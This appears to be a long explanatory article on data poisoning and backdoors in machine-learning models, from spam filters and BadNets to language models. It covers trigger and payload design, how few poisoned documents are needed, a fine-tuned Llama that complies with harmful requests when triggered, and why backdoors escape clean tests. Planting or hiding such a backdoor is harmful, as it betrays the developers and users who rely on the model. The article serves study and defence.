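# Data poisoning and backdoors in AI models: how each takes effect, and why both undermine trust

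## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and how do they overlap?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose, such as a certain phrase in a prompt or a small mark in the corner of a photograph. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning data, but poisoning and backdoors can each occur without the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack was against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attackers later targeted spam filters, malware scanners and image classifiers, and more recently the large language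 models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### How a model takes its behaviour from data

A model is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Before training, these numbers are mostly random, and so is the output. Developers run examples through the formula, measure how far each output is from the right answer (the loss), and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. They repeat this, often millions of times, until the loss stops falling by much.

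Take a spam filter. Each training example pairs an email x with a label y, either "spam" or "legitimate", and the filter f outputs a probability for each label. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. If the filter gave it 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01, a confident mistake, it is 4.6. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the average over all n examples as small as possible:

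L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Language models train the same way, except that the "label" is the next fragment of text (a token). Every document already contains these labels, so nobody has to add them.

This first and largest stage is pretraining, and most of its text comes from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training. They fine-tune it on sample answers, collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score well. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but the data is of higher quality, and people write or rate much of it. Researchers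 have demonstrated poisoning at each of these points.

Now suppose an attacker slips m examples of their own in among the n clean ones. The average simply runs over n + m examples. Nothing in the formula records who wrote an example or whether it is honest, and a poisoned example pulls on the parameters by the same rule as any other. The algorithm is working exactly as its designers intended, on material they did not intend. (A carelessly gathered dataset full of mistakes will also teach a model those mistakes. What makes it poisoning is that someone put them there on purpose.)

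If the poisoned examples contradict the clean ones, no parameters can fit both, and the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs shifts. If the poisoned examples instead all share a feature that the clean data lack, a flexible enough model can fit both groups by responding one way when the feature is present and another way when it is absent.

### The kinds of data poisoning

Broad poisoning affects how a model handles ordinary inputs, with no trigger, either across everything the model does or on one topic. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, when Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by feeding it spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter came to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. NIST calls this class availability poisoning, because users lose a service they can rely on; other writers call it indiscriminate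 or untargeted poisoning. These names fit general degradation, but broad poisoning also includes cases where a model works well in general but has learned a slant or a falsehood on one subject.

Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one chosen input, or a small chosen group, without altering those inputs at the time of use. An attacker who can set the labels in the training data can do this easily by inserting a few examples that resemble the target but have the wrong label. Research has therefore concentrated on the harder clean-label case, where someone else assigns the labels and they remain correct. This restriction is realistic because, for instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it. Under this restriction, the attacker has to change the content of the examples slightly, so that training on them changes the model's output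 on the target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that targeted attacks cause little loss of general performance, which makes them harder to detect.

To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker needs poisoned examples that pair a trigger with a payload. The trigger is the input feature that sets off the backdoor, and the payload is the behaviour the attacker wants. During training, the model learns a strong association between the two, so any later input with the trigger produces the payload. The first such attack, BadNets (Gu et al., 2017), used a small patch on images as its trigger.

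The three kinds differ most clearly in their activating inputs, meaning all the inputs on which the tampered behaviour appears. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) expresses the difference in terms of loss. A broad attacker trying to ruin a model F wants the average of loss(F(x), y) to be high, where x is an ordinary input and y its correct label. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger T to each ordinary input and wants loss(F(x + T), target) to be low, where "target" is the attacker's chosen answer. The same notation works for targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants loss(F(x*), target) to be low for one particular input x*.

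The backdoor formula puts no condition on F(x), the behaviour without the trigger, but in practice an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to add one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) state such a condition in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their attacker wants a high success rate when the trigger is present and unchanged behaviour and capabilities when it is absent.

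The attacks also differ in what the attacker must do after training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose framework the NIST classification draws on, observes that broad and targeted poisoning alter only the training data, whereas a backdoor also requires the trigger to be in the input when the model is in use. A broad attacker has nothing more to do once training has finished, but someone who plants a backdoor still needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input, unless they pick one that users will supply by accident.

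Sources classify these attacks differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks as separate categories, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning because they too act only on specific inputs. Even NIST is inconsistent. Its glossary limits "targeted" to attacks on a small number of chosen samples. Yet its chapter on generative AI gives, as an example of targeted poisoning, a model that produces degenerate output whenever a query contains a particular trigger word, which is a backdoor by the glossary's definitions. Checking which inputs activate an attack is therefore safer than relying on the label its inventors gave it.

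### Route and activation

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides data poisoning into indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy, and targeted attacks, such as backdoors. The distinction is sound, but when people use "poisoning" to mean only the indiscriminate kind, it starts to look like the opposite of a backdoor. This helps explain why people often speak of data poisoning and backdoor attacks as rival threats.

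Data poisoning is a way of attacking a model through its training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only under certain conditions, however it was introduced. The same model can therefore be poisoned and have a backdoor.

NIST uses "poisoning" for any interference with training and separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model itself. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server that combines them, so a compromised device can poison the model by sending a false update. A supplier can also tamper with a finished model before a developer downloads it. Cinà and colleagues add the case of a customer who gives an outside firm a clean dataset and pays it to train a model. The customer can test the returned model's accuracy but never sees the data the firm actually used. An attacker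 can also target the source code, including the random number generator or the open-source libraries on which training depends.

Each of these routes can produce a model that misbehaves on ordinary inputs or one that misbehaves only when a trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe all the examples below.

| Route into the model | No trigger needed | Trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Spam full of legitimate words makes a filter block legitimate mail | BadNets: a small patch on an image changes its classification |
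| Model weights | Compromised devices in federated learning send updates that lower the shared model's accuracy | TrojNN: an attacker derives a trigger from a finished network, then retrains the network to respond to it |
| Training code or model design | Dropout Attack: manipulated randomness during training lowers performance on chosen classes | Architectural backdoor: a change to the network's structure lets a trigger control its output |

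Targeted poisoning belongs in the left-hand column because the inputs it affects are unaltered. The rows are harder to separate. TrojNN does involve retraining on doctored data, but the data are the attacker's own and the attacker already holds the model, so the developer's dataset could be clean. Keeping route and activation apart matters in practice because verifying every document in the training set would address only the top row, and a search for triggers, however good, would not detect the attacks in the left-hand column.

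The same payload can occur with or without a trigger. An attacker could poison a language model so heavily that it produced nonsense in response to every prompt, but the developers would notice at the first test and discard it. Souly and colleagues instead trained models to write nonsense only after a trigger, and 250 poisoned documents were enough. Those models wrote coherent text without the trigger, so a routine test would not expose them. A harmful payload can also be subtle. A coding assistant might suggest insecure code to every user, or only when some detail in the file matches the attacker's condition, and knowing that the code is insecure is not enough to tell whether there is a trigger.

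Two related attacks, prompt injection and evasion, don't change the model's parameters. Prompt injection places hostile instructions in text that a language model reads while in use, such as a web page or a document. It works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same channel. Evasion attacks alter an input so that an untampered model produces a wrong output. Poisoning, in contrast, corrupts the model itself and can have long-lasting effects (*SAGE*, 2026).

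### Measuring a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves differently when the trigger is present, so describing it takes more than one measure, and researchers mostly use three. Clean accuracy is how well the tampered model performs on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally, and it shows how precise the backdoor is.

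One experiment by Souly and colleagues gives real values for all three. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that normally refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. In 100 of these, a harmful request contained the trigger and the answer complied. In another 100, a harmful request appeared without the trigger and the answer refused. The rest were harmless. The poison count (the number of poisoned examples) was therefore 100, and the poison rate (their share of the training data) was 10%. A separate language model then judged whether the fine-tuned model complied with or refused each test request.

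| Metric | Test input | Behaviour counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Harmful request, no trigger | Refusal | 100% |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Harmful request, similar but wrong trigger | Refusal | 93% |
| Attack success rate | Harmful request, correct trigger | Compliance | 96% |

A high score on any of these metrics is good for an attacker who uses a trigger. That includes clean accuracy, because the attacker wants the model to perform normally when the trigger is absent. The 93% is the attacker's weakest result, since the other 7% of near misses set off the payload anyway, making a tester slightly more likely to find the backdoor by accident. In a broad attack meant to wreck a model, there is no trigger to test, and the attacker wants clean accuracy to fall.

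Clean accuracy also depends on what the researchers chose to count. The 100% above covers only refusals of harmful requests, and the same model's behavior changed considerably on other tests. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% after it. In a test made up of harmless requests that sound alarming, it refused 39%, up from 6%. Most of the change probably came from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset rather than from the poison, since a comparison model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored only 50% on the science questions and refused 29% of the alarming-sounding requests. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the lower scores to the model having trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Each test had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

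Some payloads are not suited to a yes-or-no count. For the nonsense backdoor, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of text the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text, and their successful attacks ended training with increases above 200.

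Averages over many inputs can also mislead. An attack success rate of 50% might mean that the payload appears half the time on every input, or that it always appears on half the inputs and never on the others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* raises this objection to how researchers report targeted poisoning, where some targets are much harder to attack than others. The average may be of little use to an attacker who cares about one particular input, or to a defender who has to protect it.

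## How does broad poisoning change a model without any trigger?

Broad poisoning drags a model's parameters towards values that suit the poisoned examples, and a model with a single parameter is enough to show how. Suppose the model predicts the same number, m, for everyone. Its developers fit it by least squares, which means they choose the m with the smallest average squared difference from the training records. Every clean record has the value 0, so clean training gives a prediction of 0, which is correct. An attacker then adds records with the value 10 until they make up a share ε of the data (ε is the poison rate). The training loss becomes

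L(m) = (1 − ε) · m² + ε · (10 − m)²

and it is smallest at m = 10ε, which is just the average of all the records. The people the model serves haven't changed. Their true value is still 0, so the squared error for each of them is m², or 100ε².

| Poison rate | Prediction for everyone | Squared error on clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

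Raising the poison rate from 1% to 2% doubles the shift in the prediction but quadruples the added error. The shift is linear in the poison rate, while the added error is quadratic because clean training had already put m at the bottom of the clean error curve. The curve is almost flat there, so a small shift adds very little error. This helps an attacker go unnoticed, because at low poison rates the average error hardly changes even though every prediction has moved.

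If the poisoned records had carried a marker, a second parameter could have accounted for the 10s, as in a backdoor. Without one, any compromise has to apply to everyone.

### From one parameter to billions

For a model with many parameters, the same reasoning gives an approximate formula for where training ends up:

θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters that clean data alone would produce, and θ_ε for the parameters after training on the mixture. The left-hand side is therefore the shift that the poison causes.

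On the right, g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, measured at θ₀. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that loss would rise if the parameter increased. Training moves parameters downhill, hence the minus sign. (Strictly, g is the poisoned gradient minus the clean one, but the clean gradient is zero at θ₀ because clean training has already reached its minimum.)

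The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the clean loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the parameters move away from θ₀ in each direction. Because the formula uses the inverse, H⁻¹, the parameters move furthest in the directions where the clean data constrain them least.

In the one-number example, g is −20 and H is 2, so the shift is −ε × (−20) / 2 = 10ε, as before. The formula omits terms of order ε², so it holds only for small poison rates and near a minimum that the clean data define well.

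To find the effect on a particular input x, combine the parameter shift with s(x), a list of how sensitive the model's output on x is to each parameter:

change in output on x ≈ −ε · s(x) · H⁻¹ g

This expression has no on-off condition, so the output changes on every input that relies on the shifted parameters, unless the separate effects happen to cancel out. In the 2008 attack on a spam filter, for example, the shifted parameters were in effect the filter's scores for ordinary words, so any legitimate email that used enough of those words was at risk of being misclassified.

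How widely poisoning affects a model depends on how much different inputs rely on the same parameters. In a model with only one parameter, every input relies on it. In a language model, questions about vaccines and chess presumably rely on partly different combinations of parameters, so poisoned text about vaccines could change the vaccine answers substantially while barely changing the chess answers. The same mechanism can therefore damage a whole model or only its answers on one topic.

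### What one crafted example can do

The formula multiplies the poison rate by the push that the poisoned examples exert, so an attacker who can add only a few examples may try to make each one push harder. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applies this approach to the support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier widely used at the time. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary and leaves as wide a gap as it can between the boundary and the examples on either side. Only examples at the edge of that gap, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes. The rest have zero weight, so the effect of a poisoned example depends heavily on its position.

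Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), using 100 training images each time. They added one mislabelled image, about 1% of the training set, and altered it in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors on a separate set of 500 images. In the runs they present, altering this image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the mislabelled image before alteration, so the increase is the extra harm from crafting the image, beyond that of a random labelling mistake.

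The altered images look like blurred hybrids. A 7 labeled "1" became straighter at the bottom, and a 9 labeled "8" became rounder. The test digits did not change. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which builds on this work, points out that such attacks can also target classifiers that developers retrain on data collected during use.

The experiment favours the attacker. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the whole training set. They call the second assumption generally unrealistic, but suggest that the attacker could use a substitute dataset from the same source. When they repeated the attack with more poisoned images and different random samples, the average error rose steadily with the share of poisoned images, but individual results varied a lot. They attributed this variation to the small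 datasets. The small training set probably helped the attack too, since one image in a hundred has far more influence than one web page among billions of tokens.

### Measuring the damage in pretraining

Most research on poisoned pretraining has asked whether a backdoor works. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how a language model's general quality declines as the poison rate rises. They trained models with between 135 million and about 1.3 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. For each poison rate, they inserted poisoned sequences at random places in the clean text, trained a model on the result, and compared it with a clean model that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Both models then had to predict the same clean text, which neither had trained on. The outcome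 was the relative rise in perplexity:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.05 means that the poisoned model's perplexity was 5% higher. Across the poison rates that Halder and colleagues tried, the results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C · ε^a, where C sets the overall level and the exponent a determines how quickly damage grows with the poison rate. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2, as in the one-number example. The exponents they found were not whole numbers. Both a and C drifted during training, and both were higher for larger models at the end of the planned training run.

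These figures come from the kind of poison an attacker would use to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned sequence was a short chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was either random characters or French text. The experiment therefore measures how much a backdoor attack harms the model's performance on ordinary text as a side effect, not what poison without a trigger does. The figures also reflect poison rates that Halder and colleagues deliberately set higher than those used by Souly and colleagues and in other backdoor studies.

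If two models train on the same number of tokens and a share ε of one model's tokens is poison, that model trains on correspondingly less clean text. Some of the rise in perplexity may therefore come from the missing clean text rather than from the poison.

### Why the exponent might not be 2

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth enough model should give an exponent of 2. If the training loss changes smoothly with ε and the clean data define a clear minimum, then the trained parameters and the loss on clean test data also change smoothly with ε. "Smooth" here means analytic, so the change in test loss can be expanded in whole-number powers of ε, as a constant times ε, plus another constant times ε², and so on. The constant in front of ε depends on the slope of the clean test loss at θ₀. If θ₀ also minimizes that test loss, the slope is zero and the damage generally starts at ε².

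A true fractional exponent would therefore mean that real training breaks one of these assumptions. (A fitted exponent is weaker evidence than that. Over a limited range of poison rates, a linear term and a quadratic term added together can look much like a fractional power.)

Their proposed explanation is heavy-tailed data, meaning data in which rare, extreme examples carry a substantial part of the useful information. Imagine a learning method that caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. If the cap is low, the method loses genuine information from rare clean examples. Raising it recovers that information but gives the poison more influence. Suppose that the error from lost information shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β), while the error from poison grows in proportion to ε · τ^γ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point both errors are proportional to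 ε^(β/(β+γ)), and since damage goes with the square of the error, its exponent is

a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β equals γ, the exponent is 1. If extreme examples hardly matter, β becomes very large and the exponent returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues prove this rule under the stated assumptions and work through an example using a form of linear regression. In that example, the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter, and the probability that an input's size measure exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller.

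When data and parameters grow in proportion, each parameter has only a handful of clean examples. Most parameters receive no poison, but the few that do lack enough clean examples to outweigh it, and the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). When clean data are plentiful, every parameter receives some poison, but it is heavily diluted, and the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). When q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Removing three quarters of the poison would then halve the damage in the first case and cut it to a quarter in the second. Under the quadratic rule, the damage would fall to a sixteenth. Simulations of this regression model matched both exponents.

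Extending the regression analysis to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap τ. Training quickly settles the parameters in directions where the loss is steep, but makes slow progress in flat directions, where a small amount of poison can move the parameters furthest. Longer training recovers more clean information in the flat directions but also lets more of the poison's effect build up.

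This produces the observed exponents only if the loss near the end of training is approximately quadratic in the parameters and the flat directions follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Halder and colleagues report numerical evidence for the second condition from one model with about 168 million parameters. They also have to assume that their training runs ended roughly when the two effects balance, and they describe the link to language models as an open question.

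The exponent can also differ from 2 if training stops before the model reaches the minimum of the clean test loss, because the slope at that point is not zero and the linear term returns. Halder and colleagues think that early stopping is the main cause in their smaller models and that heavy tails matter more in the larger ones. If poison replaces clean text within the fixed token budget, that would probably add a roughly linear term too. The experiments show that poison can lower a model's quality on clean text, and that the quadratic rule doesn't reliably predict how fast. They don't establish what happens at very low poison rates, where Halder and colleagues warn that the same law may not hold.

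### Poisoning confined to one topic

An attacker who cares about one subject has no reason to make a model worse at everything. In a *Nature Medicine* paper published in January 2025, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues tested a narrower attack. They simulated it by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, identifies the dataset as The Pile. TechSpot reports that the team targeted three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

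In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers then rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to be adversarial. The paper does not give the clean model's rate or make clear whether the rise is relative or in percentage points, so the figure supports the claim that harmful answers increased but is a poor guide to how often a patient would see one. The poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

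For a model's answers about vaccines, the poison's share of the vaccine text is probably more relevant than its share of the whole dataset, which makes an effect from so little data less surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.01% of a training set is about vaccines. Poison that makes up 0.001% of the whole set is then a tenth of the vaccine text. This resembles the data-poor case in the regression model, where poison affects few parameters but has a strong effect on those. The attacker's access to the data also matters, and Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

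Benchmark scores can stay almost unchanged because few of the questions cover the poisoned topic. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about vaccines, and the poison makes a model miss five of those 10 that it would otherwise have got right. Its score falls by half a percentage point. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error from the choice of 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points, so someone without a clean copy of the model to compare it with would have no reason to suspect anything. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites a data-poisoning study with this pattern of results when it concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence of safety.

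Research on editing a model's weights supports the idea that false information can affect only the targeted facts. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, without poisoning its training data. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. The experiment shows that a model can give wrong answers on chosen facts and still look competent in the same field, but not that poisoned text would be equally precise.

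Broad poisoning is therefore always active on the subject it affects, so anyone who asks a poisoned model about that subject may get a tampered answer. Testers don't have to guess a secret trigger, but they can still miss the poisoning if they don't ask about the right subject or don't recognise that the answer is false.

Alber and colleagues developed a screen for the second of these tasks. It compares a model's medical statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between items such as drugs and diseases. Artsi and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that also penalizes false alarms. NYU Langone adds that it works in close to real time, can run on consumer hardware and does not depend on which model produced the text. The screen does not repair the poisoned parameters, and it needs an agreed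 set of facts to check against. Medicine often has one, but many other things an attacker might want to influence do not, such as a model's opinion of a company or a politician, which someone could try to shift by posting comments on the web.

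## How does a backdoor stay dormant, and what happens when the trigger appears?

A backdoor stays dormant because it depends on a feature that ordinary inputs lack. One extra parameter in the least-squares example is enough to show this. Clean records still have the value 0 and poisoned records the value 10, but each record now also carries a marker z, which is 1 on the poisoned records and 0 on all the others. The model predicts m + w·z, where w is the weight of the marker, and the training loss becomes

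L(m, w) = (1 − ε) · m² + ε · (10 − m − w)²

Without the marker, no single prediction could suit both groups. Now both terms reach zero together, at m = 0 and w = 10, which gives

prediction = 0 + 10 × marker

The model makes no error on clean inputs and produces the full payload on marked ones. The poison rate no longer affects the final value of w, which settles at 10 whether the poison is 10% of the data or 0.1%. A lower rate only means more training steps, because the slope of the loss with respect to w is −2ε(10 − m − w), which shrinks in proportion to the poison rate ε.

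The clean records contribute nothing to that slope. The marker is 0 in all of them, so w·z is 0 for any w, and adding more clean records would not push w back towards zero. In the formula for broad poisoning, this means the clean loss has no curvature in the direction of w. Tests on clean data miss the backdoor for the same reason, since a model with w = 10 scores exactly as well on them as a model with w = 0.

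The attacker needs the clean records because they constrain m. If the training set held only poisoned records, any m and w that add up to 10 would fit perfectly. Training that starts with both at zero would raise them equally and stop at m = 5 and w = 5. The model would then predict 5 for everyone without the marker, so the payload would affect ordinary behaviour. Adding clean records forces m to 0 and w to 10, so the whole effect depends on the marker. This is why an attacker who controls the entire training set still includes normal examples. The 100 refused requests without a trigger in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment served this purpose.

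The marker also has to be rare in honest data. If honest records with the marker make up a share c of the training set, the best prediction for a marked input is the average over all marked records, 10ε / (ε + c). When c equals ε, the payload shrinks from 10 to 5.

### BadNets

A network has to learn to detect the trigger from pixels or words, because real data have no separate column that marks it. The network must do this with the same parameters that do its normal work. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that ordinary training can produce such a detector.

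A customer may outsource a network's training but specify its architecture. An attacker who could change the architecture might build one part to do the task, a second to detect the trigger and a third to select between their outputs. With the architecture fixed, the attacker has to make a single network do all three through its weights alone.

The first experiments used handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so no clean image contained the trigger. They then added mislabelled copies with the trigger to the training set and kept the correctly labelled originals. In 90 runs, one for each way of turning one digit into another, the single-pixel backdoor raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, from 0.5% for a normal network.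 The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In another version, the network was trained to classify every triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger. When a stop sign had the sticker on it, the backdoored model was meant to label it a speed limit sign.

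| Sticker used as trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

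All three backdoored networks got worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, the class to which the attack had added mislabelled stop signs, even though the averages in the table look good. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on that class fell by 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. Adding more triggered images to the digit training set made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. Dormancy is therefore a matter of degree, because a real network has to share parameters between its clean and triggered behaviour, which the one-marker model separates perfectly.

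A sticker can also confuse a classifier by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this effect by showing stickered signs to a normal network, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A network trained to give a random wrong answer whenever it saw the yellow square got only 1.3% of such signs right, so the backdoor caused most of its errors.

The networks had learned something close to a marker. In the digit classifiers, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues tested the role of these neurons in a version of the network whose final layers they had retrained for Swedish signs. Multiplying the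 weights into those neurons by 20 was roughly like increasing w. It cut accuracy on stickered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, although accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

### Why there is room for a second rule

BadNets showed that some networks can hold a backdoor, but not which learning problems allow one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a condition for when a classification problem with two classes allows a backdoor. The paper defines a trigger as any change to an input that leaves its correct label the same, such as adding an invisible pixel to a spam email.

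The condition for a dormant backdoor is spare capacity, called memorization capacity. For a classifier that labels natural inputs correctly, this is the largest number of separate groups of inputs that the same type of model could label in any combination without changing its answers on natural data. The groups must contain inputs that natural data essentially never produce.

Manoj and Blum prove that a working trigger exists if and only if this capacity is at least one, counting only groups that the attacker's available triggers can produce. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned examples the proof requires depends on the type of model and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples.

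For example, a linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total is above or below zero. If it takes images of 784 pixels, but natural images vary in only 700 independent directions, natural data don't constrain the weights in the other 84, so the capacity is at least 84. The marker in the least-squares example was one such unused direction. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If there are enough of them, and natural examples are far from the boundary between the classes, a change in a random direction will probably lie mostly along unused ones.

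For a linear classifier whose natural inputs fill a region around the boundary without gaps, the capacity is zero. Any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some natural inputs, so the attacker can't change the model's answers unnoticed.

Besides having unused directions, a model can have capacity for a backdoor because it is more flexible than the task requires. Manoj and Blum consider inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1, with natural data spread evenly over the whole range. If the correct rule switches its answer s times along the range and the model can switch up to d times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because an isolated exception uses two switches, one to enter the wrong answer and one to leave it.

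This suggests using a model with no spare capacity, and one of Manoj and Blum's results supports the idea in a limited setting. A linear classifier with a strict enough limit on its weights cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset, so its failure to fit reveals the attack. But setting that limit requires prior knowledge about the clean data that developers rarely have. Manoj and Blum also cite experiments supporting the theory that models must memorise rare examples to do well on real data, which contain many unusual cases. Removing the spare capacity would therefore probably reduce ordinary performance.

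The proofs assume that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a model that makes no errors on the training set. Manoj and Blum point out that the standard theory behind the proofs does not explain why neural networks generalise to new data. Their result explains why flexible models are vulnerable to backdoors, but it cannot be used to calculate the capacity of a large language model.

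### Following the signal through a language model

*Gaperon* (2025) introduced a suite of English-French language models with two backdoors planted during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The models are convenient for studying backdoors because a change of language is harmless and easy to measure. Five researchers at Inria in Paris, some of whom helped build the models, published three studies of them in 2026.

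In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter version. This model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At every position in the text, it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to the values in that list in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

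Their main tool, activation patching, needs three runs of the model:

1. In the triggered run, an English text ends with the trigger, and the researchers save all the internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the trigger with noise, and the model goes back to English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but paste in one saved activation, for example the output of a single attention head.

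If the patched run moves back towards French, the pasted component must have carried some of the trigger's effect. To put a number on this, Kulumba and colleagues took D, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, and calculated

recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

The median D was about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise in its place. A component with 50% recovery would raise D to about 2.3, halfway between the two. The reverse test puts a corrupted activation into the triggered run and measures how much of the French disappears, which shows whether that component is necessary.

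The trigger is nine tokens long, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from all nine positions into the last one. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens, the heads they tested had almost no effect. Rearranging whole words reduced the heads' effect much less.

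*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports a more conspicuous pattern in backdoored text classifiers. Some heads that normally put most of their attention on a meaningful word, such as "brilliant" in a film review, switched to the trigger word when it was present. Removing such heads improved accuracy on triggered inputs. In Gaperon, the final position gave any one trigger token no more than about 12% of its attention on average. The two kinds of model differ in too many ways to tell which pattern is more typical.

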